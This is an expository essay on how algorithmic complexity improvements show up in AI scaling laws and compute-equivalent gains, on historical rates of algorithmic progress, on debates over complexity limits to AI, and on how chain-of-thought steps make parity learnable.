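# How Gains in Algorithmic Complexity Appear in AI Scaling Laws, and Whether They Can Be Forecast

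## Two ways of measuring how cost grows

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a class of problems, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route between two towns. Algorithmic progress means finding procedures that reach the same result with less work. Some new procedures save a fixed share of the work, say half, whatever the size of the task. Others make the work grow more slowly as tasks get larger, and these can make it practical to solve problems that no faster machine could have handled with the old procedure.

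People who train AI systems also make improvements, through new network designs, new training recipes and better data. Unlike computer scientists, they measure the benefit by how much less computation a training run needs to reach a given quality. We need terms from both fields to discuss whether a change in growth rate would show up in these measurements and whether anyone could forecast it.

### Steps against problem size

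Computer scientists measure the work an algorithm does by counting its basic steps as a function of the input size, n. For sorting, n is the number of items in the list. For opening a combination lock by trying every combination, n is the number of dials. If each dial has ten digits, a lock with three dials has 1,000 combinations and a lock with four has 10,000, so each additional dial multiplies the work by ten. Growth is exponential when the number of steps is multiplied by a fixed factor each time n rises by one, and 2^n is the standard example.

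Sorting takes far fewer steps. A simple method compares every item with every other and takes about n² steps, while better methods take about n log n, where log n is how many times n must be halved to reach 1. For a list of 1,024 items, OpenDSA's textbook chapter *Faster Computer, or Faster Algorithm?* gives 1,048,576 steps for n² and 10,240 for n log n. Both methods run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. In the same chapter's example, a machine ten times faster lets an n² algorithm handle an input about 3.16 times as large in the same time, but lets a 2^n algorithm add only about three to n, for example from 13 to 16.

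An algorithm's asymptotic complexity is how its step count grows as n becomes very large, and it is written in O-notation. A function f is O(g) if f never exceeds some constant multiple of g. Rosalind, a teaching site for bioinformatics, compares an algorithm that takes n² steps with one that takes 2n + 20. The n² algorithm is faster up to n = 5 and slower from n = 6 onwards. The ratio of 2n + 20 to n² never rises above 22, so 2n + 20 is O(n²). The inverse ratio grows without limit, so n² is not O(2n + 20). Making every step of the linear algorithm a thousand times slower would only move the crossover to about n = 2,010. Theorists therefore ignore constant factors, but these factors matter to a practitioner whose inputs all lie below the crossover.

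Two inputs of the same size can also take different amounts of work. One sorting method takes items one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already in order. A list of 1,024 items needs 1,023 comparisons if it starts out sorted and 523,776 if it starts in reverse order. Luck helps much less with the lock, because a person finds the combination halfway through on average, and each extra dial still multiplies the work by ten. Computer scientists usually quote the worst case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, it is often a more reliable gauge of difficulty than the average case, unless one makes fairly specific assumptions. The notes also mention problems whose best known algorithms fall between the two classes, with running times such as 2^√n.

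### Loss against compute

Machine learning researchers measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Its training compute C is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of adjustable parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For example, training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses this approximation, as does most of the field.

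Loss measures model quality, and lower is better. For each token in a test text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token as the next one. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. The model's loss on the text is the average over all tokens.

A scaling law is a curve that relates the two:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

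Researchers fit E, A and α to the results of training runs. E is the irreducible loss, the uncertainty in the text itself, which no amount of compute removes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put it at 1.9 for a large web corpus, and list fits by other groups that run from 1.68 to 2.01. What lies above E is the reducible loss. Taking logarithms gives

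log(L − E) = log A − α·log C

which is a straight line of slope −α on a log-log plot, where equal distances stand for equal multiples.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) interprets α in two ways. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−α), and halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured α = 0.093 for small versions of the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. At that value, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the reducible loss, and halving it takes roughly 1,700 times the compute. If α were only 0.026 lower, at 0.067, halving the reducible loss would take about 31,000 times the compute.

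Unfortunately, the fitted exponents are also unreliable in the second decimal place. Only the reducible loss follows a straight line, so the exponent depends on the value of E, the loss floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits Pythia, a public family of models, and finds that leaving out the floor changes the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), one set of runs gives a compute exponent of 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with one. A fit to the same runs that allows the slope to change gives about 0.115 at small scale and 0.032 at large scale. Exponents from different studies are therefore hard to compare. A fair test of two methods needs the same data, floor and range of compute.

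### Gains as a factor of compute

Most people find it hard to judge how large an improvement a fall in loss from 2.6 to 2.5 is. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) expresses such improvements as a compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Suppose a model is trained the old way with compute C, and a new technique improves its performance at the same C. If C′ is the estimated compute the old way would need to match that performance, the CEG is C′/C. The paper is about techniques that developers add after the main training run, such as web browsing, but the method is general.

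Gundlach and colleagues turn this number into a function. For an old method A and a new method A′, the CEG function f(C) is defined so that A′ with compute C/f(C) performs as well as A with compute C. Most estimates consist of a single CEG multiplier, which is the value of f at one compute level. An improvement is scale-invariant if f has the same value at every compute level, and scale-dependent otherwise.

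Two hypothetical improvements on one old method can serve as an example. The old method's reducible loss is 4 at 10^16 FLOP and halves with every ten-thousandfold increase in compute, a slope of about 0.075. The "parallel" improvement has the same slope but needs a third of the compute to reach the same loss. The "steeper" improvement halves its reducible loss with every thousandfold increase, a slope of about 0.10.

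| Reducible loss | Old method (FLOP) | Parallel improvement (FLOP) | Gain | Steeper improvement (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^16 | 3.3 × 10^15 | 3 | 3.3 × 10^15 | 3 |
| 2 | 10^20 | 3.3 × 10^19 | 3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 30 |
| 1 | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 300 |

On a log-log plot, the parallel improvement's line stays a factor of three to the left of the old method's, while the gap between the steeper line and the old one widens as runs get larger. A team that compared the methods only at the top row would have measured a gain of 3 for both improvements and had no reason to prefer either. If the lines are extended to smaller runs, the steeper one crosses the old one at about 10^14 FLOP. Below that the old method is better, much as n² is smaller than 2n + 20 for short inputs.

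Both patterns occur in practice. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, but 29 times less to reach 2.5. A current Transformer and one with older components had almost the same slope, 0.093 against 0.089. Gundlach and colleagues also describe a gain that depends on scale without a simple change of exponent, which comes from a revised rule for dividing compute between model size and data. If the old method stops improving altogether, f is undefined beyond that point, because no amount of compute would let the old method catch up.

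Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain, as Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains in its newsletter. When the gain changes with scale, its value depends on whether it is calculated from the compute used by the old method or the new one. Gundlach and colleagues start from the *old* method's compute, which gives the steeper improvement in the table a gain of 30 at 10^20 FLOP. Davidson and colleagues start from the *new* method's compute. If the steeper method uses 10^20 FLOP, the old one would need about 9.3 × 10^21 to match it, a gain of 93. The effective compute of that run is therefore about 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, in units of the old method, and a different reference algorithm would give a different figure. For the parallel improvement, both definitions give a gain of 3.

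### Problems whose sizes nobody has recorded

A smaller constant factor is only analogous to a sideways shift in a scaling curve, and a lower growth rate to a steeper slope, because the two kinds of analysis vary different things. An analysis of sorting varies the size of the problem, n, and always requires a fully ordered list. The scaling law L = E + A·C^(−α) has no variable for problem size. It describes how the quality of the answers changes with compute, C, on a fixed set of problems, namely a body of text.

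The text does contain problems that have sizes. Predicting one token requires adding two-digit numbers, predicting another requires following a chess game for forty moves, and a great many require only grammar and a few facts. The loss averages over all of them, and nobody has recorded how many there are of each size. Suppose a new method mastered long multiplications on which the old one could only guess. A blind guess at one digit out of ten gives a loss of 2.3. If such digits make up one token in a million, perfect answers lower the average loss by 0.0000023, too little to notice on a scaling plot. On a test of only those digits, the same method would lower the loss from 2.3 to zero.

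A slope can also arise from the mixture alone. In a model that Zhao and Ren analyse, text consists of features. The r-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to r^(−ζ), and it adds an amount proportional to r^(−β) to the loss until the learner has seen it once. The reducible loss then falls with the amount of data D as D^(−(β−1)/ζ). This exponent depends only on the features' rarity and importance, which the model takes as given, and not on the number of steps in any computation. So a changed slope is at best indirect evidence that the complexity of some computation has changed. Ho and colleagues say that machine learning "resists traditional computational complexity analyses", and measure savings in compute instead.

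### Discovery and payoff

Forecasting an algorithmic gain can mean predicting when someone will find a better algorithm, or predicting how much an existing algorithm will help at a thousand or a million times the compute used to test it so far. Much confusion about the predictability of AI progress comes from treating these as the same question.

Developers routinely forecast full-scale results because testing every design choice at that scale would cost too much (Jha, Onuţu and colleagues, 2026, *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*). They train small models, keep the best loss at each compute level, fit a curve and extend it. Jha and colleagues report that a fit using 1% of the usual experimental budget differs from the full fit by about 1.6% in predicted loss, on average, at 10^29 FLOP. Nobody has trained a model at that scale, so the 1.6% is a gap between two extrapolations. Zhao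 and Ren add that an error in the exponent matters more the further one extrapolates. A shallow slope also turns small errors in loss into large errors in compute. With a loss floor of 1.9 and α = 0.093, a 1.6% error at a loss of 2.4 means an error of a factor of about 2.2 in compute.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that a single test is enough to measure a gain known to be scale-invariant, while measuring a scale-dependent gain requires tests at many scales.

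Scaling laws can't predict when someone will invent the next method, because each law describes a method that somebody has already written down and run. Compute may still affect discovery indirectly. Forethought argues that scale-dependent methods become easier to spot as experiments grow, since a large enough advantage survives even a poor implementation. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* claimed that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that the three largest advances the article named had all begun at tiny scale, and distinguished whether a gain depends on compute from whether small runs can predict it. These seem to be separate questions, because the gain from the steeper improvement in the table grows a hundredfold, yet accurate small runs of both methods at two compute levels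 would be enough to predict all of it, provided that both lines stay straight.

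## What changes when exponential cost becomes polynomial

A steeper scaling line can raise an improvement's gain from 3x to 300x, but only as compute grows 100-million-fold. When the cost of solving a problem falls from exponential to polynomial, the gain grows much faster than that, and the new method can solve problems that no computer could solve before.

### How large a problem fits the budget

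Suppose we can run 10^12 steps, which takes about 17 minutes on a processor that performs a billion steps a second. A method that takes 2^n steps can solve problems up to about n = 40, while one that takes n³ steps can solve them up to n = 10,000. The last column of the table is for a cubic method that takes a million times as many steps as the n³ method.

| Steps available | Largest n at 2^n steps | Largest n at n³ steps | Largest n at 10^6 × n³ steps |
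|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 30 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10^12 | 40 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10^15 | 50 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 10^18 | 60 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

With a thousand times more compute, the exponential method can handle an n that is larger by ten, while the cubic methods can handle an n ten times as large. The exponential method gains the same ten from any starting point, so if it could already handle n = 1,000, it would reach only n = 1,010. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, estimate that parallel computing gives a speed-up of about a million on supercomputers, which would add only 20 to n.

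The plain cubic method's speedup over the exponential method depends on n, so no single multiplier can describe it. At n = 10, the exponential method takes 1,024 steps and the cubic method takes 1,000. The cubic method is 130 times faster at n = 20, about 10^7 times faster at n = 40 and about 10^24 times faster at n = 100. At a billion steps a second, the cubic method solves a problem of size 100 in a millisecond, while the exponential method would take about 40 trillion years.

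The two conventions for compute-equivalent gain also give very different figures. If we give the old method 10^12 steps, it can solve a problem of size 40. The new method needs about 64,000 steps for the same problem, so the gain is about 1.6 × 10^7. If we instead give the new method 10^12 steps, it can solve a problem of size 10,000. The old method would need about 10^3010 steps for that, so the gain is about 10^2998. The second figure is correct, but it compares the new method with a computation that nobody could ever run, so saying which problems have become solvable is more informative.

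The wasteful cubic method is slower than the exponential one on small problems and faster from n = 36 onwards. At n = 35 it takes 4.3 × 10^10 steps against 3.4 × 10^10, and at n = 36 it takes 4.7 × 10^10 against 6.9 × 10^10. A comparison at n = 30 would show the new method to be 25 times slower, although at n = 50 it is about 9,000 times faster. Because 2^n grows so quickly, even a much larger constant delays the crossover only a little. A constant of 10^9 moves it to n = 47, and a constant of 10^12 moves it to n = 58.

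### The optimal search tree

A binary search tree stores items in order, so a program can find any of them by starting at the top and choosing left or right at each branch. Searches for items near the top are the shortest, so the items that people look up most often should be there. The task is to find the tree with the shortest average search, given how often people look up each item. The obvious method is to try every possible tree. Three items allow 5 trees, ten items allow 16,796, and forty allow about 2.6 × 10^21.

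Nearly all of this work is repetition. Whichever item goes at the top, the items before it form a smaller tree on the left and the items after it form a smaller tree on the right. For the whole tree to be the best, each smaller tree must be the best for its items. A program can therefore find the best tree for every run of neighbouring items, starting with the shortest runs, and store the results. For a longer run, it tries each item at the top and looks up the stored results for the two sides. With n items this takes n(n+1)(n+2)/6 trials, which is 11,480 for forty items. Computer scientists call this technique dynamic programming. Intermediate steps can also remove exponential work from some learning problems.

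*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) credits Donald Knuth with the cubic solution in 1971, and T. C. Hu and A. C. Tucker with an n log n solution in the same year. (Knuth's paper is better known for a quadratic version, and Hu and Tucker's trees hold items only at their tips, so the family combines two closely related problems.) On this account, the running time went from exponential to nearly linear within a year, and the best exact solution has had the same growth rate ever since. The improvement from cubic to n log n was also large. With 10^12 steps, an n³ method can handle 10,000 items and an n log n method about 29 billion.

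### How often such gains have occurred

Before 2021, claims about the pace of algorithmic progress rested on a few famous cases. Sherry and Thompson describe one in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of their study. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of about 43,000.

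To find out whether such cases were typical, Sherry and Thompson reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They identified 113 algorithm families, each containing the algorithms that solve one problem. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case asymptotic complexity of its family, and they excluded approximate, parallel and quantum algorithms. The average family has eight algorithms, but only 1.44 improvements on the first one.

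At discovery, 31% of the families had exponential complexity or worse, 50% had polynomial complexity that was quadratic or higher, and 19% had a complexity of n log n or better. Just under half have improved little or not at all since, even for large problems. Another 14% have improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because someone replaced an exponential algorithm with a polynomial one. Since that 14% is only about 15 families and about 35 started out exponential, most of the exponential ones seem to have stayed that way.

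The rate of 1,000% a year is an average, and these families did not improve every year. Sherry and Thompson spread the total gain evenly over the years since 1940, or since the first algorithm if that came later. A single move from 2^n to n³ at n = 1,000 is a gain of about 10^292, which averages out to a factor of about 4,500 a year over eighty years. Gains can also arrive unevenly when the first algorithm is not exponential. One example is the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Ulf Grenander proposed it in 1977 with an n³ solution and soon improved that to n². Shamos reached n log n within two years of the first solution, and in 1982 Kadane reached n, a growth rate that has not been improved since.

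For the remaining families, the comparison with hardware depends on the size of the problem:

| Problem size n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 18% | 6% |
| One million | 30% | 15% |
| One billion | 43% | 28% |

The hardware measure is SPECInt, a processor benchmark, from 1978 to 2017. The draft puts the hardware gain since 1978 at a factor of 50,000, or roughly 32% a year. The median algorithm family overtakes that gain only at a problem size of 1.06 trillion. A user with a thousand items to process would have gained more from new hardware than from better algorithms in four families out of five. *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021), MIT's news article about the study, gives the 43% figure for "large computing problems" but omits the 18%.

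These results hardly depend on how one divides problems into families. The draft used 128 families instead of 113 and found that 27% were exponential at discovery and 13% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The shares that improved faster than hardware were 17%, 30% and 45%, and the median rates were the same. The choice of textbooks as a source is a more serious worry, because textbook authors probably prefer problems that have a clever algorithm to teach.

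Sherry and Thompson also estimate how often algorithm families move from one time complexity class to another. For each year, they divide the number of families that made a given move by the number in the starting class, then average over 1940 to 2019. The chance of moving from n³ to n² was 1.55% a year, and the chance of moving from n² to n was 0.5%. If these rates were constant and no other moves occurred, half of the cubic families would become quadratic in about 44 years, and half of the quadratic families would become linear in about 138. The rates varied, however, which limits their use for prediction. The starting class also includes families that cannot move because they already have the best possible algorithm.

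The pace was highest in the 1970s, when researchers created 23 new algorithm families and improved 34% of existing ones, and it has fallen since. Sherry and Thompson suggest that the easy discoveries were gone, that researchers had turned to approximate methods, or that many algorithms could not be improved further. Liu (2021) tested the last explanation by collecting lower bounds, which are proofs that no algorithm for a problem can beat a certain growth rate. Over three-quarters of the problems had algorithms very close to their bound. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites a stricter count from later work by Liu and others, in which 64% were exactly at the bound. Much of the slowdown is therefore probably due to algorithms having little or no room left to improve.

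### Why the cost class can mislead

These changes in growth rate don't by themselves show practical progress, since a better growth rate may bring no benefit in practice and a bad one may do little harm.

Constant factors are the best-known reason. Sherry and Thompson checked whether better growth rates tend to come with worse constants. Only 11% of the papers gave exact step counts, so the two researchers worked out the counts from published pseudocode where they could. This covered the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. Including the constants barely changed the gains. Where the cost went from exponential to polynomial, the constants fell by 28% on average. The researchers caution that the other 35% of families may be different, because a complicated algorithm's steps are harder to count and its constants may also be larger.

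Fast matrix multiplication is the standard exception. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 has a better growth rate than the schoolbook method, but Sherry and Thompson know of no implementation of it or its successors, because the constants are so large. Multiplying two N × N matrices the schoolbook way takes about N³ steps. If a new method took a million times N^2.4 steps, it would be faster only once N^0.6 exceeded a million, which happens at N = 10^10, or matrices with ten billion rows. Against a 2^n method, the same constant postponed the crossover only to n = 36. Large constants are therefore mainly a problem when the old method is already polynomial.

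Smaller constants can matter too. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes Knuth on an experiment with four algorithms for connecting all the points of a network with the lowest total weight. Knuth expected the most sophisticated algorithm to be the fastest, but it was two to three times slower than Kruskal's, a much older method. This was partly because it used the processor's fast memory poorly, but mainly because of a constant factor that O-notation hides.

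A polynomial algorithm can be impractical even when its constant factor is small. With 10^12 steps available, an algorithm that takes n^11 steps can handle only n = 12. An exponential algorithm that takes 1.1^n steps can handle about n = 290, and it takes fewer steps than the n^11 algorithm until n is well into the hundreds.

A second problem is that the terms "exponential" and "polynomial" usually describe an algorithm's worst case. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through n stops. The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether some choice of true and false for n variables makes a logical formula true. Every known exact algorithm for either problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Both problems are NP-hard, so neither has an exact polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which most theorists doubt.

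Yet people solve large instances of both problems. Li and colleagues mention a tour of 85,900 stops whose exact solution took 136 years of processor time. At a billion steps a second, that is about 4 × 10^18 steps, enough for a 2^n method to handle only about 62 stops. They add that the solution required special analysis of that one instance, so other tours of this size may not be solvable. The SAT results that Gwern cites are more routine. A planning program translated one of its tasks into a formula with 19.89 million variables and found a solution in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. Formulas from real planning tasks have a lot of structure, which the program can use to avoid most of the search.

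When typical instances are this much easier than the worst case, replacing an exponential algorithm may change very little. One example is linear programming, the task of finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints. The usual method, simplex, can take exponential time on specially constructed problems but is fast on most real ones. The ellipsoid method of 1979 was the first with a polynomial guarantee. Practitioners stayed with simplex because it was faster on the problems they had, even though the worst-case bounds implied that the ellipsoid method would let them solve much larger ones.

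People can also avoid exponential running time by accepting an approximate answer. For the travelling salesman problem, Li and colleagues describe a cubic-time algorithm whose route is at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. It can handle 100,000 cities in minutes. Some methods come much closer in practice. Gwern mentions a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the optimum by 2007.

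Li and colleagues surveyed 118 important problems to see how common this is, largely the same ones that Sherry and Thompson had studied. Approximation significantly improved the growth rate for about a fifth of them. Between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard problems became polynomial. When Li and colleagues calculated speed-ups for particular problem sizes and error limits, 85–90% of the problems had no noticeable benefit, a few had an enormous one, and hardly any fell in between.

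Some of these gains are also less useful in practice than they appear in theory. For certain problems, the user can choose the permitted error ε, and the cost is polynomial for every fixed choice. Li and colleagues give the example of n^(1+1/ε), which is n³ when the permitted error is 50% but n^11 when it is 10%. The method that could handle only twelve items also had a cost of n^11.

Memory can also become the limit once an algorithm is fast enough. The cubic method for search trees stores about n²/2 costs. These take about 0.4 GB for 10,000 items but 40 GB for 100,000, which is more than the 32 GB that Rome and colleagues treat as typical. A user with a thousand times more compute would run out of memory before reaching the size listed in the table of steps. Rome and colleagues found that in nearly 80% of 118 families, no algorithm since the first has asymptotically reduced memory use.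 In 17% of families, the user has to choose between a faster algorithm and one that needs less memory. Hardware improvements have helped only a little, since they estimate that the speed of access to main memory has improved by only 3% a year since 2000.

### Does complexity limit what AI can do?

Some writers have inferred from complexity theory that even very intelligent machines could not achieve much more than people do. Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, argued that the cost of most interesting real-world problems grows faster than linearly, and often exponentially. If designing a more intelligent AI is such a problem, each increase in intelligence takes more work than the last, so there is no runaway growth. Nathan Myhrvold argued similarly that some mathematical problems are so hard that people who work on them need never fear for their jobs.

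As Gwern reconstructs the argument, most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or similarly difficult, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Solving slightly larger problems brings slightly larger rewards, which have small long-term consequences. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from these premises but rejects nearly all of them.

The objection about worst cases and exact answers applies to the first premise. An agent planning deliveries needs only a good route through the actual towns, and it can use any regularity in the map. It can also change the task. For example, painting lines on a warehouse floor lets a robot that is bad at finding its way manage without a better algorithm. Myhrvold's own examples also count against him. He cites chess and Go as games that machines have mastered, but both become enormously harder as the board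 grows, and Go may belong to an even harder class than the NP problems.

Gwern next points out that two agents whose costs grow at the same rate can still differ greatly in speed. Better code and specialised chips can make an agent faster by several orders of magnitude, and it can also acquire more computers. Gwern concludes that the agent might then handle inputs two or ten times as large, which is more than a slight difference. This is wrong if the cost is truly exponential. Making a 2^n method a thousand times faster raises the largest feasible n from 40 to 50, and doubling it to 80 would take about 10^12 times the compute. The objection works for tasks whose cost is polynomial in practice, so it depends on the first objection.

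The objection about rewards seems stronger, because it holds even if hard problems stay hard. In a competition, a small advantage can make a large difference to the result. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358, with Magnus Carlsen at his peak of 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, a shipping company that removed the last 1–2% of waste from its routes would gain a lot on its rivals, because its profit margin is only a few per cent. But this argument applies only when there are rivals, and someone who wants to simulate a larger molecule doesn't get this extra benefit from being slightly better than everyone else.

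Gwern adds that small advantages accumulate over time, and that the owner of one capable system can copy it onto every available machine. A million systems of human ability could change the world even if they solved only problems that people can solve.

Gwern claims that any one of these objections, if true, destroys Naam's argument. That is right if the argument is meant to prove that the effects of AI must be small. But refuting it gives no reason to think the effects will be large, and Gwern concludes only that complexity classes offer little guidance about what humans or AI systems can do. Setting a limit would require working out how compute and data translate into performance on particular tasks, and what that performance is worth.

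Li and colleagues are less optimistic about approximation. A neural network of a given size performs a fixed number of calculations, or a multiple of that number if it reasons in several steps. It therefore cannot solve every problem exactly for inputs of every size, and must approximate. Few classical problems have approximate algorithms with guarantees, so Li and colleagues expect many of the functions AI systems learn to lack guarantees too.

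This is a good reason to doubt that such systems will be reliable on every input, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will be useful. Planning a delivery route, for example, doesn't require a guarantee that holds for all possible maps. The survey found no approximate algorithms for 60 of the 118 problems, in some cases only because a yes-or-no question has no nearly correct answer or because few researchers had been interested. It leaves a systematic study of which problems are provably hard to approximate to future work.

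Complexity limits should be most effective in cryptography, because designers deliberately choose problems that are hard to solve. Even there, as Gwern notes, the documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe an intelligence agency that tampers with computers in the post, taps cables and steals private keys, which remove the need to solve the hard problem.

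## How intermediate steps remove exponential cost in learning and reasoning

The program that finds the best search tree avoids exponential work by solving small pieces of the problem first and storing the results. AI can avoid exponential work in a similar way when a task comes in steps and each step has its own right answer. Researchers have worked out two cases in detail, one where a network has to learn a rule from examples and one where a trained model has to carry out a long procedure without making a mistake.

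### A rule that gives no partial credit

In a parity problem, a secret set of k positions determines the parity of every n-bit string. The parity is 1 if those positions hold an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. A learner sees random strings with their parities and has to work out which positions are in the set to predict the parity of new strings.

Suppose the strings have five bits and the secret positions are 1, 2 and 4. The string 0 1 0 1 0 has ones in two of those positions, 2 and 4, and two is even, so its parity is 0. A learner that has found positions 1 and 2 but missed position 4 gives the right answer when bit 4 is 0 and the wrong answer when bit 4 is 1. It is therefore right half the time, no better than chance. A learner that chooses positions 1, 2 and 5 does no better, because the parity of any wrong set matches the parity of the secret set on exactly half of all strings.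 Accuracy stays at 50% until the learner has exactly the right set, and then it jumps to 100%.

There are only ten ways to choose three positions out of five, so one could try them all, but there are about 5 × 10^20 ways to choose 20 positions out of 100. As with the combination lock, a guess with one wrong position looks no closer to correct than a guess with every position wrong.

This is especially bad for neural networks, which learn by gradient descent. Training repeatedly changes each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, which works when a slightly better guess has a slightly lower loss. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, explain that for parity, the gradient is almost the same whichever set is the secret one. Its variance across the possible sets has an upper bound inversely proportional to the number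 of sets. When that number is exponentially large, even a tiny error in computing the gradient hides the part that depends on the secret set.

### Learning parity with and without steps

*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) constructs weights with which a simplified one-layer Transformer computes parity perfectly, so the difficulty is in finding those weights. The paper proves that if training has less than about nk bits of memory and goes through the data a fixed number of times, it needs 2^Ω(k) examples to do reliably better than chance, where Ω(k) means at least some constant multiple of k. A single example reveals almost nothing about the secret set, so the learner has to combine many of them, and a network this small cannot retain enough information from them.

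Wen and colleagues then added a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a language model writes before its final answer. For the string 0 1 0 1 0, the chain is 0, 1, 0. The first number is bit 1, the second is the parity of bits 1 and 2, and the third is the parity of all three secret bits, which is the answer.

Each number now depends only on the one before it and a single new bit, so the learner can test positions separately. The first step always matches bit 1 but matches every other bit only half the time. The learner can then look for the bit that determines whether the second step differs from the first, and so on. Finding 20 secret positions among 100 this way takes at most 2,000 comparisons. Wen and colleagues proved that a Transformer trained on such chains needs only about n examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. In their proof, the network first learns the correlation between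 each step and its secret bit. This makes it attend more strongly to that bit's position, until it attends to almost nothing else. The last layer then learns how to combine the bit with the previous number.

Their experiments used standard Transformers of one to four layers. On 30-bit strings with one to four secret positions, the number of examples needed without a chain of thought rose steeply with each added position. Wen and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, though four values of k are limited evidence for that. The contrast is clearer for a one-layer network on 100-bit strings. Without the chain, it reached the limit of ten million examples once there were four secret positions. With the chain, it learned every case they tried, from 20 secret positions to all 100, and the number of examples needed grew roughly in proportion to k.

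The experiments use smaller problems than the proofs cover. The two positive theorems apply when k lies between n/log⁵n and n/log⁴n, up to a small adjustment, and that range contains no whole number until n is at least several thousand. So the experiments show that the effect also occurs in small problems, but they don't test those theorems directly.

The lower bound also doesn't cover training that repeats the same data many times, and Wen and colleagues found that repetition helps. They trained networks without a chain on 10,000 strings of 20 bits with six secret positions. Nearly all of them reached perfect accuracy within 1,000 passes through the data, compared with five passes for networks trained with the chain. But a four-layer network that learned the rule from 50,000 examples failed to learn it from a million. Kim and Suzuki's analysis suggests a possible reason. In a small sample,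 two different parity rules can by chance agree on slightly more or less than half the strings, which can give a partly correct guess a weak training signal. These accidental correlations shrink as the sample grows.

### How the steps have to be arranged

Kim and Suzuki instead combined the secret bits in pairs, then combined the results in pairs, and so on until one answer remained. Eight secret bits require seven combinations in three levels. Their strongest result is for teacher forcing, in which the network receives the correct earlier steps while it learns each later one. In this setting, the network can learn any parity in a single gradient update, given somewhat more than n² examples.

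Without teacher forcing, the network has to build on its own earlier steps, and mistakes in these steps grow as they pass up the levels. Kim and Suzuki added a filter that blocks a level's output while the level below is still producing uninformative values. The network then learns one level per update, so it needs log₂k updates. It still needs the correct intermediate values during training, because the loss compares every step with them.

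The experiments compared four versions on 64-bit strings, with up to 32 secret bits and 100,000 examples. The network trained only on final answers stopped improving almost at once and gave outputs close to zero, halfway between the two possible answers. A network trained on the steps, but without teacher forcing or the filter, learned some of the lower levels and then became unstable, and its final answers never improved. The other two versions solved the problem. The network therefore needed both the intermediate steps and a way to stop early errors from spoiling later steps.

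Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, studied how well networks generalize to strings they haven't seen. The task was to compute the parity of all T bits in a string, so there was no secret set to find. Their bound on the error grows exponentially with T if the network answers in one pass, but only linearly if it writes out the steps. Each step combines only two values, which a network can do with small weights whose exact values don't matter much, whereas combining T bits at once requires larger and much more precise weights.

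This is weaker evidence than the results of Wen and colleagues. Both bounds are upper limits on the error, so the exponential one doesn't prove that one-pass learning fails. The bounds also assume an idealised learner that finds solutions at least as small and as tolerant of disturbance as the ones Lintilhac and Shaikh constructed. The linear growth leaves out terms in the exponent that depend on T. In experiments on related functions, the most complex ones their small Transformers learned combined five bits at a time, and these took many times longer to train than the simpler ones.

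### Where the steps come from

In all of these results, someone who already knows the secret set writes the correct steps. This makes the learning problem much easier, which raises the question of what happens when the steps are messier or nobody supplies them.

*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies training data that mixes steps from several sources, which all reach the same correct answers by different routes. It shows that learning from this mixture can be as hard as breaking certain codes, even when the steps of any one source would be easy to learn from.

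Their proof for two sources uses one source whose steps add no information beyond the final answer when that answer is 0, and another whose steps add none when it is 1. If the first source contributes only examples with answer 0, and the second only examples with answer 1, the learner gets correct steps for every example but learns no more than it would from the answers alone. This holds even if every example is marked with its source. A second result covers sources that contribute at random, with examples that are not marked by source. In that case, a modest number of examples from any one source would be enough for learning, but no practical number of mixed examples is.

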